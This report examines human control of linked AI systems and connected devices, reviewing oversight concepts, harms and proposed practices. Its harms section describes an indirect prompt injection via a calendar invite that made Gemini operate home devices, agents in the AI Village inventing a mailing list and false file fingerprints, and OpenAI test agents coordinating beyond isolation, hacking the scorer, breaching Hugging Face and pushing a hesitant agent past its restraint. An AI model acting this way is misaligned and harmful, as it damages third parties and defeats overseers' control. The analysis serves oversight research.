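# Keeping human control of interconnected AI-driven systems: proposed practices, the harms they target and what they leave open

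## What are interconnected AI-driven systems, and what does it mean to control them?

An interconnected AI-driven system consists of two or more products or software agents, at least one of which uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make decisions, linked so that what one does depends on another. A small example is a voice assistant that controls the heating based on calendar entries. A larger one, spanning two firms, is purchasing software that bargains with a supplier's sales software. Engineers have linked machines for decades, and questions about who may switch them off are just as old, but an AI part chooses its own next step, so the people who linked the parts cannot list in advance everything the system will do. Governments, standards groups, internet governance forums and practitioners have proposed practices for keeping people in control of such systems. Most of these practices are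 voluntary, and they are still being revised.

### Agents, devices and links

An AI agent is software in which an AI model plans a step towards a goal, acts through tools such as a web browser or a payment service, observes the result, and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use essentially this definition in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, which the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The agents they study run on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. These models only produce text, so ordinary software around the model, called the "harness", turns the text into actions and feeds the outcomes back. The harness can also hold an action until a person approves it. Unlike a program that answers one question and stops, an agent can use each result to choose its next step.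 If the first hotel it finds is full, for example, it can try another hotel or other dates.

A connected device is a physical product that exchanges data over a network. Some devices sense (a thermometer, a motion detector), some act (a lock, a boiler), and many do both. *Knox* (2026), a paper on safety guarantees for smart buildings, describes the usual arrangement, in which a central hub such as Alexa or Google Home communicates with devices from several makers and runs automations the user has programmed. The most common automation is the "routine", a fixed rule that triggers an action when a particular event occurs. Routines don't require AI, which becomes involved when an assistant starts to choose the actions itself.

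A link is any channel through which one part affects another. Suppose a household has an AI assistant, an online calendar, an electronic front-door lock and a heating system. A resident enters a plumber's visit for ten in the calendar, which serves as a shared file because the assistant reads it too. At ten the assistant sends the lock a command to open, and the lock returns a message that the door is open. The plumber props the door open, the hall cools, and the thermostat turns on the boiler. The lock affected the heating system through the air in the hall, without any message passing between them. A shared environment like this is the link people most easily leave out of a diagram of the system.

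For example, a manufacturer's buying agent might be allowed to order up to 500 pumps at no more than £90 each. It sends an offer to a distributor's selling agent, receives a counter-offer and accepts it, which triggers an order, an invoice and a delivery. Each agent has its own principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the two principals want different prices. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the firm Pactum already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

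### Seeing, permitting, stopping and reversing

Human control means that an identifiable person can see what a system is doing, decide what it may do, stop it and, where possible, reverse its actions. In the household example, this means the resident can find out that the door is open and why. She can decide whether the assistant may open it at all, for whom and at what hours, and she can halt the assistant without leaving the door in an unsafe state. Reversing an action is the hardest of the four, because relocking the door undoes the command but doesn't remove anyone who has already walked in.

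The European Union's AI Act addresses many of the same points for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what people overseeing such a system should be able to do, including interpret its output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and use a stop button or similar procedure to halt the system in a safe state. Reversing an output does not necessarily reverse its effects. A bank can overturn an automated refusal of credit, but once an invoice has been paid, reversing the system's output does not undo the payment.

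Others define control differently. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, follow the phrase "meaningful human control" from the debate over autonomous weapons into wider AI policy and find no universally accepted meaning for it. Their own definition combines understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Traceability is important after an accident, but it does not help anyone stop one in progress, which is a reason to keep it separate from the four powers.

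*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that the powers of review and intervention are inseparable. This is sound advice for designers, but some deployed systems provide one without the other. Reid and colleagues mention Meta's director of alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), who watched her own agent, built on the open-source framework OpenClaw, delete all her emails. She could see what was happening, but that did not prevent the loss. They also warn of arrangements in which reviewers can approve requests but have no authority to pause the workflow, withdraw the agent's access or roll back what it has done. The manufacturer in the pump example can switch off its buying agent in a moment, but it cannot cancel an accepted order alone. It needs the distributor's cooperation, a dispute procedure in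 the contract or a court, all of which work at human speed.

Human oversight is the part of control that consists of watching a system, understanding it and intervening. It depends on the person as well as on the controls. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work for an effective overseer: causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and fitting intentions. A supervisor with an excellent dashboard and a working stop button doesn't meet these conditions if she is too tired to use them or doesn't care to. Several people can also share the work. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an operator may monitor single outputs, a domain expert may review borderline cases and developers may study behaviour over time. Dividing the work this way creates a risk that the person who notices a problem can't stop it. The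 paper treats oversight as one layer within wider risk management, because oversight cannot deal with every risk.

### In command, in the loop and on the loop

Practitioners use three phrases to describe how closely a person is involved in an AI agent's work. Sagar Shah, a consultant at McKinsey, set them out at a London conference on 16 September 2026, according to an account on the legal-news site Mondaq. A "human in command" is in charge of the process from start to finish. The agent may prepare work but takes no binding action without the person's sign-off. Shah's example was agents that negotiate contracts. A "human in the loop" shares in the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. A "human on the loop" supervises an agent that runs a repeatable task, and steps in when needed.

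Some writers use "in the loop" more loosely, for anyone who can intervene in every decision, whether or not the system waits for her. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, think this blurs the most important distinction, and propose drawing it causally, by what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can take effect, she is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes ahead by default, and she could only have prevented or changed it, she is on the loop and works as a switch. They therefore see the two as different in kind, whereas a well-known scale of automation treats them as adjacent degrees, placing "the computer acts if the human approves" one step below "the human has a limited time to veto".

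By this test, Shah's human in command is also in the loop, because a person must approve every binding step before it happens. The word "command" adds scope, since it covers the whole process rather than one decision. One house can therefore use all three forms. The resident may require the assistant to ask before it unlocks the door to a visitor (in the loop), but let it adjust the heating while she keeps an override on her phone (on the loop). She may also stay in charge of the whole arrangement, with the final say on anything that binds her (in command).

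On-the-loop supervision also varies with its timing. A person watching live can stop a decision, one who reads the logs each evening can only improve later decisions, and one who sets limits beforehand shapes what the system may do without being present when it acts. In Baum and Laux's example of how these roles can mix, the occupant of a self-driving car must confirm lane changes and can override the route, but she cannot correct an emergency stop in progress and can only adjust the sensitivity of the brakes in advance. They suggest that setting limits in advance may stay workable for agents too fast and too numerous to supervise live, but leave the full argument to later work. They add that oversight from any of these positions is effective only if the person has the information, capacity and authority to exercise it.

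### Why control of each part does not add up

*SHACR* (Marghalani, Aljoby and Arslan, 2026) gives the example of a home with a robot vacuum, a motion sensor and an electronic lock, controlled by three rules. The first runs the vacuum on a schedule. The second sets a "someone is present" flag when the sensor in the entrance hall detects movement. The third unlocks the front door in the daytime whenever that flag is set. If the vacuum crosses the hall during the day, the sensor detects it, the second rule sets the flag and the third unlocks the door, even when nobody is home.

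The resident controls every part of this by any ordinary standard, since she wrote or accepted each rule and can read it or switch it off. Yet she never permitted the vacuum to open the door, and no single rule lets it do so, because the behaviour comes from the parts acting in combination. *Discovering IoT Physical Channel Vulnerabilities* (2021) had described nearly the same chain five years earlier, and pointed out that an attacker could cause it deliberately by offering apps that each work correctly in isolation.

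She lacks a description of how the parts affect one another. Marghalani and colleagues tested how much such a description helps. They had a language model look for conflicts among 203 rules in 70 apartments, first from the rules alone and then with a map of where the devices were and what physical effects they had. With the map, the model's classification errors fell by 36.7 per cent, and its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms, rose from 0.59 to 0.79. Adding a balanced set of worked examples raised the score to 0.95. The researchers built both the method and the testbed, so the figures are weak evidence about an ordinary home, where somebody would have to draw the map and keep it current. But they used the same model with and without the map, so the finding that the map helped is hard to dismiss.

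Makers of home systems promise little about how connected devices will behave together. *Knox* notes that routines are "for convenience only" according to Google Home's guidance, but objects that smart spaces are safety-critical anyway; one failed automation heated a room to 40°C.

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why governing each software agent does not govern the system they form. Some failures occur only when agents interact, so testing one agent cannot reveal them. The system's failures cannot be broken down into failures of particular agents. And one agent's ordinary mistake can spread or grow as others act on it. A sceptic may answer that companies cope even though they are made of fallible people whose mistakes combine. Reid and colleagues partly agree, since limited permissions, separation of duties and audit trails all carry over from managing staff. But they think the comparison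 fails where agents act faster than anyone can intervene, where many copies of one agent share a flaw, and where the threat of dismissal or liability does not deter. That seems right, though it makes the difficulty a matter of degree, since two slow agents that exchange a form once a day pose roughly the same problem as two clerks.

### Single, shared and open governance

How much of an interconnected system a person can control also depends on who owns its parts. Reid and colleagues sort systems by the least governance that any two agents in an interaction have in common. They call the settings singular governance, federated governance and open environments; the plainer names below refer to the same settings.

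| Setting | Who makes the common rules | Grounds for trusting another agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single governance | One organisation, for every agent | The organisation knows where the agent came from | A firm's own help-desk agents |
| Shared governance | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform that sets terms | The agreement or the platform vouches for it | Buying and selling agents under a standing contract |
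| Open governance | Nobody, though some parties may adopt voluntary standards | Verification, or none at all | An agent that deals with strangers on the open web |

Under single governance, one organisation can in principle exercise all four powers over every agent. Under shared governance, each organisation keeps these powers over its own agents but depends on the common framework for their interactions with other organisations' agents. In the open setting, an organisation can restrict its own agent, verify what it can, and otherwise assume that the other party may be hostile.

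An organisation can also change setting without noticing. A firm that builds a customer-service agent for human customers may believe it governs the whole system, but it no longer does once a customer sends her own agent to argue about a refund. Reid and colleagues write about organisations and language-model agents, and their scheme fits households less well. A resident owns the lock, the boiler and the hub, but their makers may each control the software inside. A home can therefore look like single governance to the resident but behave more like shared governance when a maker updates the software.

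### How far deployment had gone by mid-2026

Reid and colleagues describe the state of deployment based on consultations with people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They thank ten people for these consultations, so their account, which they call a snapshot, is an informed impression rather than a survey.

Inside firms, they found many agents but few deliberately connected ones. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start several agents to work on parts of a task in parallel. Staff used agents to write code, do research and arrange schedules, mostly where a person or a program could check the output. Different employees' agents might still interact by accident through a shared document, calendar or codebase. Customer-facing agents worked under tight limits, processing submitted documents or answering queries from a set procedure.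 Where such a system had several agents, one typically handed the whole case to the next, and often only one was active at a time. Even start-ups, which are more willing to take risks, mostly sold similarly restricted agents.

Consumers were adopting agents with fewer formal checks. Anyone can install an open-source agent such as OpenClaw or Hermes and give it an open-ended task without a risk department's approval, and such agents had begun to appear among the users of companies' services. Payment firms were preparing for them. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things, launched in Australia in January 2026.

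The more recent September panel, reported by Mondaq, suggests the same. Shah expected that in most live uses a person would still approve consequential actions, or take part in the decision, for the next six to twelve months. He expected more repeatable work to move to supervision over 24 to 36 months. This is one consultant's estimate, and he said it depended on the risk of the task. Another panellist, the technologist Rob Price, thought firms were neglecting the agents that other organisations would send to them.

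Work on agents that operate physical devices appears to lag behind work on software agents. The Internet Research Task Force's group on communication between connected devices, *T2TRG* (2026), noted in slides for a July meeting that the many current efforts on agents across the internet's technical bodies were mainly about software and the cloud. The group's session covered how an agent discovers a physical device and acts on it, and whether some of the necessary technology is missing.

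## What harms arise when AI-driven systems are linked?

Few organisations had deliberately linked their agents by mid-2026, so the record of harm is short and uneven. It includes laboratory tests, a public experiment, a stock-market crash that predates today's AI models, and one company's internal test that damaged another company's systems. These cases involve five mechanisms: errors spreading from one system to the next, private data leaking from one user to another, an outsider's hostile instruction passing from one product to another, many systems making the same move at once, and agents acting together in ways nobody assigned.

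For each case, it helps to ask whether the harm reached anyone outside a test and what the link contributed to it. One way to judge the link's contribution is to consider whether the same agent would have failed working alone, with no other agent or device attached. Some failures would still occur, and the link only spreads them, while others would not happen without it.

| Mechanism | Main case | Where the harm occurred | What one system could have done alone | What the link added |
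|---|---|---|---|---|
| An error spreads | AI Village contact list, 2025 | A public experiment; the loss was time | Invent the list | Three more agents searched for it |
| Private data leaks between users | Meeting summaries, 2023, and later studies | Tests only | Reveal a secret to one reader | More readers, and messages between agents that nobody checks |
| A hostile instruction travels | Calendar invitation, 2025 | A demonstration on a product in public use | Produce misleading or abusive text | Lights, shutters and a boiler |
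| Many systems act alike at once | Flash Crash, 2010 | A live market | Sell heavily | A fall across thousands of securities |
| Agents act together outside their assignment | Hugging Face, July 2026 | An internal test that harmed an outside company | Try to cheat on its own test | Pooled discoveries and hundreds of participants |

### An error that spreads

AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal for about two hours a day. Each agent has its own computer, and they talk in a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025 the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. An agent based on OpenAI's o3 model referred to a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people, according to *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the project.

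The o3 agent instructed another agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list's contents, although several people repeatedly told them that the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk. According to the project's timeline, also from AI Digest, o3 also reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. The agents were told in a message that one of them had probably made the list up and that they had all then recorded it in their memories.

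Nobody was harmed, and the event went ahead with 23 people attending. But the case shows unusually clearly which fault was one agent's and which was the group's. Single language models are known to invent facts, and AI Digest found o3 more prone to this than the others. The other agents accepted the claim and wrote it down. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent can check a doubtful claim against the log of its own actions within one session, but the grounds for the claim disappear as the agent summarises its history and then summarises the summaries. The conclusion remains in the notes, so the next agent to read them treats the claim as settled.

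That may be why the human corrections failed for so long, though AI Digest is more cautious and says it is still exploring why only some information enters the agents' collective memory. The same group ignored artwork that another agent, Gemini, had made for the event and emailed to all of them. So errors do not spread automatically, and true and useful information may not spread at all.

Small error rates add up even when no agent does anything as odd as this. Suppose a purchase passes through five agents, and each does its step correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.98 multiplied by itself five times:

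0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one purchase in ten therefore contains a mistake, although each agent makes one at most once in fifty times. With twenty steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to about 67 per cent. The calculation assumes that later agents never catch earlier mistakes, so the results would be better if they sometimes did. Reid and colleagues' account of where agents do well suggests when agents are likely to catch them. They think agents suit software work because a program can check the output and errors surface quickly. In long-range planning, nobody has a correct answer to compare with, and an early error compounds through every later step.

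The assumption of independence also fails when the agents run on the same model, because an invoice with an ambiguous date may mislead every copy in the same way. Shared errors can make the simple chain more reliable. If all five agents failed on exactly the same purchases, all five would be right 98 per cent of the time, rather than 90 per cent. But shared errors weaken the protection when one agent checks another. Suppose the first agent errs in 2 per cent of cases and the checker independently misses 2 per cent of those errors. A mistake then gets through in 0.02 × 0.02 of cases, or one in 2,500. If the checker is a copy that misreads the same invoices, it catches none of the errors, and a mistake gets through in one case in fifty. A firm that multiplied the two rates would underestimate its rate of undetected mistakes fiftyfold. Real systems fall between these extremes, and a firm cannot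 tell where from the two agents' separate accuracy scores.

Buying the checker from a different supplier only partly helps with this. The AI Village agents ran on models from three companies and still converged on the phantom list, because they all read the same chat. Using different models helps when similar models would share a blind spot, but much less when all the models receive the same false information.

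An error can also return to the system that made it. *When The AI Ghosts Start Talking To Each Other* (2026), a note for businesses from the British law firm HCR Law, describes a loop in which one system makes a recommendation, a second acts on it, and a third feeds the resulting data into later decisions. In the earlier example, the manufacturer's buying agent might misread the stock level and order too many pumps. The distributor's forecasting software would record a jump in demand and raise the price, which the buying agent could then treat as a reason to order more. Each system would have responded sensibly to its input, but the original mistake would now look like market data. HCR Law presents the loop as a risk to prepare for and reports no case of it.

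### Private data that reaches the wrong person

An assistant that serves several people holds information that some of them should not see. The same fact may be appropriate to share with one person but not another, so removing every sensitive fact would not solve the problem. For example, a doctor may pass a diagnosis to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity defines privacy as the flow of information according to the norms of the setting it came from. Most tests of AI models in this area build on her theory.

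*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model keeps a secret when it summarises a meeting. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to generate 20 transcripts, combining five kinds of secret with four kinds of news that everybody needed. In each transcript, three people discuss a secret about a fourth, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the fourth must not find out. They also mention the news, such as a deadline. The fourth person then joins with another colleague, and nobody raises either subject again. The researchers asked a model to respect privacy and write a summary that would go automatically to all five.

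Each model summarised each meeting ten times, and GPT-4 revealed the secret in 39 per cent of summaries and ChatGPT in 57 per cent. GPT-4 revealed it at least once in 80 per cent of the meetings, and ChatGPT in 85 per cent. This second measure is closer to the experience of a team that uses such a tool every week. Asking the models to reason step by step first did not help; GPT-4's rate moved from 39 to 40 per cent. InstructGPT, an older model, leaked the secret in only 9 per cent of summaries but left out the public news in 64 per cent, so its users could have missed the deadline.

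The study provides limited evidence about linked systems. It tests models from 2023 on only 20 invented meetings, with one model and no second agent. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests agents that operate several applications, notes that tests of this kind examine models in isolation, using single text prompts built from hand-written or template scenarios. The meeting leak is strictly a single-agent failure, though the model connects people who would otherwise have kept their conversations separate.

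Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *MuPPET*, come closer to isolating the effect of the group. They wrote 562 workplace group chats with the help of a model, and gave an assistant private background about the employee it spoke for. In one comparison, the assistant received the same material twice, once for a reply to one colleague and once for a reply to the whole group. Both versions included a note on who should not learn the sensitive information. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14.2 per cent of private replies and 26.7 per cent of group replies. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the rates were 9.9 and 23.5 per cent. Six of the seven models leaked more often in the group, and the exception, a small open model, leaked about 60 per cent of the time either way.

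Since the secret and the conversation stayed the same, the larger audience is the most likely cause of the difference. The assistant has to track what each person present already knows, and one mistake reaches all of them. The newer figures are lower than GPT-4's 39 per cent, but they are not directly comparable because the two tests use different tasks and count leaks differently. *CI-Work* (2026), a third test, used office tasks and found violations of privacy norms in 15.8 to 50.9 per cent of cases across nine models.

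Linked agents can leak sensitive data in the messages they send one another, a risk that a single assistant does not have. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, studied systems in which a coordinating agent hands work to others. They found sensitive data in 68.8 per cent of the messages between agents but in only 27.2 per cent of final outputs. An audit of only the final outputs would have missed 41.7 per cent of the violations. A leak inside the system may harm nobody while all the agents belong to one firm and nobody reads their messages. It becomes serious when one of the agents belongs to a supplier, or when the messages are stored in a log that many employees can open.

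The meetings, group chats and office tasks in these studies are all invented, so none of the studies counts real people whose privacy an assistant violated. Language models wrote much or all of the material, and two of the studies also used a model to judge the answers. The failure was common under test conditions, which is some reason to expect it in use, but the results don't show how often it happens in any real office. A leak is also the hardest of these harms to reverse, because anyone who has read the summary still knows the secret even if the file is later changed or deleted.

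### A hostile instruction that travels

The household assistant in the earlier example reads the resident's calendar and can open her front door. Other people can write in that calendar by sending her an invitation. In 2025 three security researchers, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, demonstrated the risk in a Tel Aviv flat, according to Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025). They sent a user of Google's assistant Gemini a calendar invitation containing hidden instructions. After the user asked for a summary of the week's events, the lights went out, the shutters on four windows rolled up and a boiler came on.

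Security specialists call this an indirect prompt injection. An outsider puts text where an AI model will read it, and the model treats the text as a command from its user. This weakness is in the model and can do damage without a second product. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) covers 14 attacks, and in some of them Gemini only produced spam links or abuse. The attack on the boiler worked because the assistant was connected to the home system. The resident had allowed the assistant to read her calendar and, separately, to operate her devices. Together, the two permissions gave anyone who could send her an invitation some influence over her heating. Instructions can also pass from agent to agent when one accepts another's request without checking who authorised it.

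The demonstration used real devices and a product on public sale, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation, though weaker than an actual attack. The researchers reported the flaws to Google in February 2025, months before they published, and Google introduced several defences, including more requests for the user's confirmation. Andy Wen, who manages security for Google's office products, told Wired that no malicious hacker had exploited the flaws. He also said the researchers had changed the default settings for who may add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that some of the 14 attacks worked through the subject line of an email or the title of a document instead. If so, those attacks did not depend on the calendar settings, but it remains unclear whether the devices would have moved under default settings.

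Wen described real attacks of this kind as "exceedingly rare" in August 2025. Even if he was right, the rate probably depends on how much an attacker can gain. An attacker can gain more from an assistant that can unlock a door than from one that can only summarise email, so each new link makes an existing weakness more useful to attackers.

### Many systems acting alike at once

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what became known as the Flash Crash. The programs involved were ordinary trading algorithms, not language models, so the case shows how much harm linked automation can do without anything like a modern AI agent. Staff of the two US market regulators published their findings that September, and the CFTC collects them on its page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

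According to the executive summary reproduced in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010), the main share indices had already lost more than 4 per cent since the previous day's close. They then fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and rebounded almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds traded that day moved similarly, some by 10 or 15 per cent.

The regulators traced the sudden drop to one large sale. A fund manager had set a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at one of the regulators, valued them at more than $4 billion in his statement *Crash Cart* (2010). According to the findings quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the program was meant to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It would therefore sell 900 contracts after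 a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 2,700 after a minute in which it traded 30,000, whether the price had risen or collapsed.

This rule makes sense if heavy trading means that there are many willing buyers, which was not the case that afternoon. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly passed them on to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the regulators' figures for one 14-second stretch, in which these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Real demand was close to nothing despite the enormous volume, and a program that measured only volume could not detect this. Other traders, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the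 corresponding shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the stock market.

Each of these programs could do its job correctly and still contribute to the crash. The selling program followed its setting. The fast traders were prudent to avoid being left with a falling asset, but the effect was ruinous because they all did it together. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit". Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the regulators' account did not convince everyone in the business, so the exact trigger remains open to argument, though this does not change how fast the market fell and recovered.

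Applying this to AI agents requires an inference. The 2010 programs came from different firms, and they behaved alike because they faced the same incentives and watched the same prices. Agents built on the same model would share those influences and also a way of interpreting the news. If fifty manufacturers' buying agents read the same report of a pump shortage and all decide to order a year's supply that morning, they will create the shortage they read about, though each order looks reasonable by itself. Reid and colleagues expect failures across whole populations of agents mainly in the open setting, where no common rules bind the parties, but the 2010 crash happened on a stock exchange, which has rules and a regulator.

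### Agents acting together outside their assignment

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI published its account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. On the same day, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three had spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

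OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. However, about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace its credentials and bring in outside investigators.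 Agents also used four accounts on other companies' services, according to OpenAI (2026), and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

| Date (July 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents set up the main message board |
| 11 | The attack on Hugging Face begins, by Wijk and colleagues' dating; OpenAI's timeline has first steps on the 10th |
| 12 | The attack winds down as many agents' runs end |
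| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 19 | OpenAI's security monitoring flags unusual activity |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

The attack was disclosed five days after it began, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents after nine. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, from a talk OpenAI gave in August, that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel certain credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. Until then, Hugging Face could defend its own servers but did not know whom to ask to switch off the agents.

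OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents had searched Hugging Face's database for the test's solutions. After reading the agents' recorded reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a shortcut to the answers and expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built that check into its version of the test, so the answers the agents already had would have passed.

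Much of this was single-agent misbehaviour, and a lone agent with an impossible task might well have tried to cheat. Models have long found unintended ways to score well on tests, which researchers call reward hacking. These agents also rarely gave up on tasks that had no solution. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board.

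The message board let agents build on each other's findings. OpenAI describes agents dividing up the work and offering expertise in exchange for help. Some stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access and information for the group. Others, according to Wijk and colleagues, ran experiments that could make them fail their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The investigators judge that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone.

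Agents also took on one another's goals. OpenAI reports that one agent paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A model may show less restraint than it did when tested alone if other agents keep sending it messages in which they treat the forbidden step as the agreed plan. The agents were less united than their own word for themselves, "swarm", suggests. They obstructed one another's work, and one complained on the board that others had ignored its requests to pause.

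The incident had features of both a "deployment" and a "test". It did real harm to Hugging Face, but the agents were running in an internal evaluation with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. That may be true, but no outsider has confirmed it, because the agreement with the investigators excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

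Their figures also need some caution. They had little time to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they relied on OpenAI's account of the earlier training and the later intrusion into its own systems. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. The report also covers only one case. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, but that count doesn't separate lone agents from groups, and public data on incidents remain scarce.

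Staff at OpenAI had seen early signs of this. In late May one team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity brought down an internal service, and the security staff who repaired it cleared the board without understanding what it was for. Those leading the repair did not know about the May observation, or did not grasp its importance, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The staff who noticed the first sign and the staff who could have kept the tests switched off worked for the same company, which should have been the easiest of the three governance settings.

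## Who is proposing best practices, and what do they recommend?

Two groups have written much of the advice on keeping people in control of linked systems. The older group works on internet governance and began discussing connected devices in 2008. The newer group, made up of security agencies, governments and research organisations, published its main documents on AI agents in 2026. All of the advice is voluntary, though laws or contracts may require some of the same measures.

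### Connected devices at the Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual meeting under United Nations auspices where governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society discuss internet policy. Between meetings, open working groups write up what their members regard as good practice. One group's 2018 paper, *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence*, considers only cases where connected devices, large data sets and AI work together. It lists eight practices, with a disclaimer that they do not express the UN's opinion.

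Two of the eight are about the debate itself. The group wants people to define their terms narrowly and to write rules about what an application does, whatever technology it uses. The other six deal with cooperation on privacy and security, human rights, biased data, transparency, securing products before sale, and small firms' access to the market. None of the eight requires that anyone be able to override or stop a device, and the definition of connected devices that the group borrowed describes them as exchanging data "with minimal human intervention". The group thought industry self-regulation might be the best way to handle security flaws, because it did not want regulation to stall innovation.

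The following year's draft, the IGF's *Best Practices Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2019), came closer to addressing human control through the idea of "correct (and justified) trust". People who trust a system too little miss its benefits, while those who trust it too much run risks they have not noticed. Excessive trust overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When the group asked the public about its definition, one respondent answered that some principles must be absolute, and that software should never make a life-or-death decision without human involvement. Another preferred "informed and controlled" trust, in which users are told about changes in how a company handles their data and can opt out.

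The group published these replies but kept its own wording. Its theme for the year was how to encourage the use of these technologies to address social problems, so it treated trust mainly as something people need before they will adopt them. But a resident can rightly trust her front-door lock completely and still have no way to stop it when something goes wrong.

A separate IGF group, the Dynamic Coalition on the Internet of Things, has discussed connected devices since the forum's 2008 meeting in Hyderabad and drafted good-practice guidelines in 2018. At the 2024 meeting in Riyadh, its members asked for a shorter text that also took account of emerging technologies. The result was the IGF DC IoT's *Global Good Practices in IoT* (May 2025).

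The "Human Oversight" passage in the revised guidelines is two sentences long, about 25 words. It recommends "human intervention mechanisms" in automated systems used in high-stakes environments, and trust based on ethical principles and accountability. The cybersecurity section runs to about 350 words. It specifies a type of encryption and names five internet security standards, with the kind of attack each one helps to prevent. A lock manufacturer's engineers could use the cybersecurity section as a list of requirements, but the oversight passage does not specify which environments count as high-stakes, who should be able to intervene, or how quickly.

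Security matters for control, since a burglar who takes over a lock takes control of it from the resident. The guidelines also contain some useful advice outside the oversight passage, which is that organisations should expect systems to fail sometimes, limit their reliance on them, design in recovery and settle who is responsible. But in the home described earlier, where a robot vacuum sets off a motion sensor and the front door unlocks, the door would still open even if every device proved its identity and encrypted every message, because authentication establishes only which device sent a command and not whether the resident wanted the result.

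The 2025 text mentions AI in each of its five parts, mostly as a tool for classifying data, detecting intruders, predicting failures or saving energy. It contains little about AI that decides what the devices do.

### What the 2025 workshop on agents asked for

A month after the coalition finished its revision, the IGF held a one-hour workshop on AI agents at its annual meeting in Norway. The programme entry, the IGF's *WS #283 AI Agents* (2025), lists questions about what safeguards users need and whether existing law can balance an agent's autonomy with human oversight. The three organisers, one of whom worked for Google, planned to take the findings back to product development teams.

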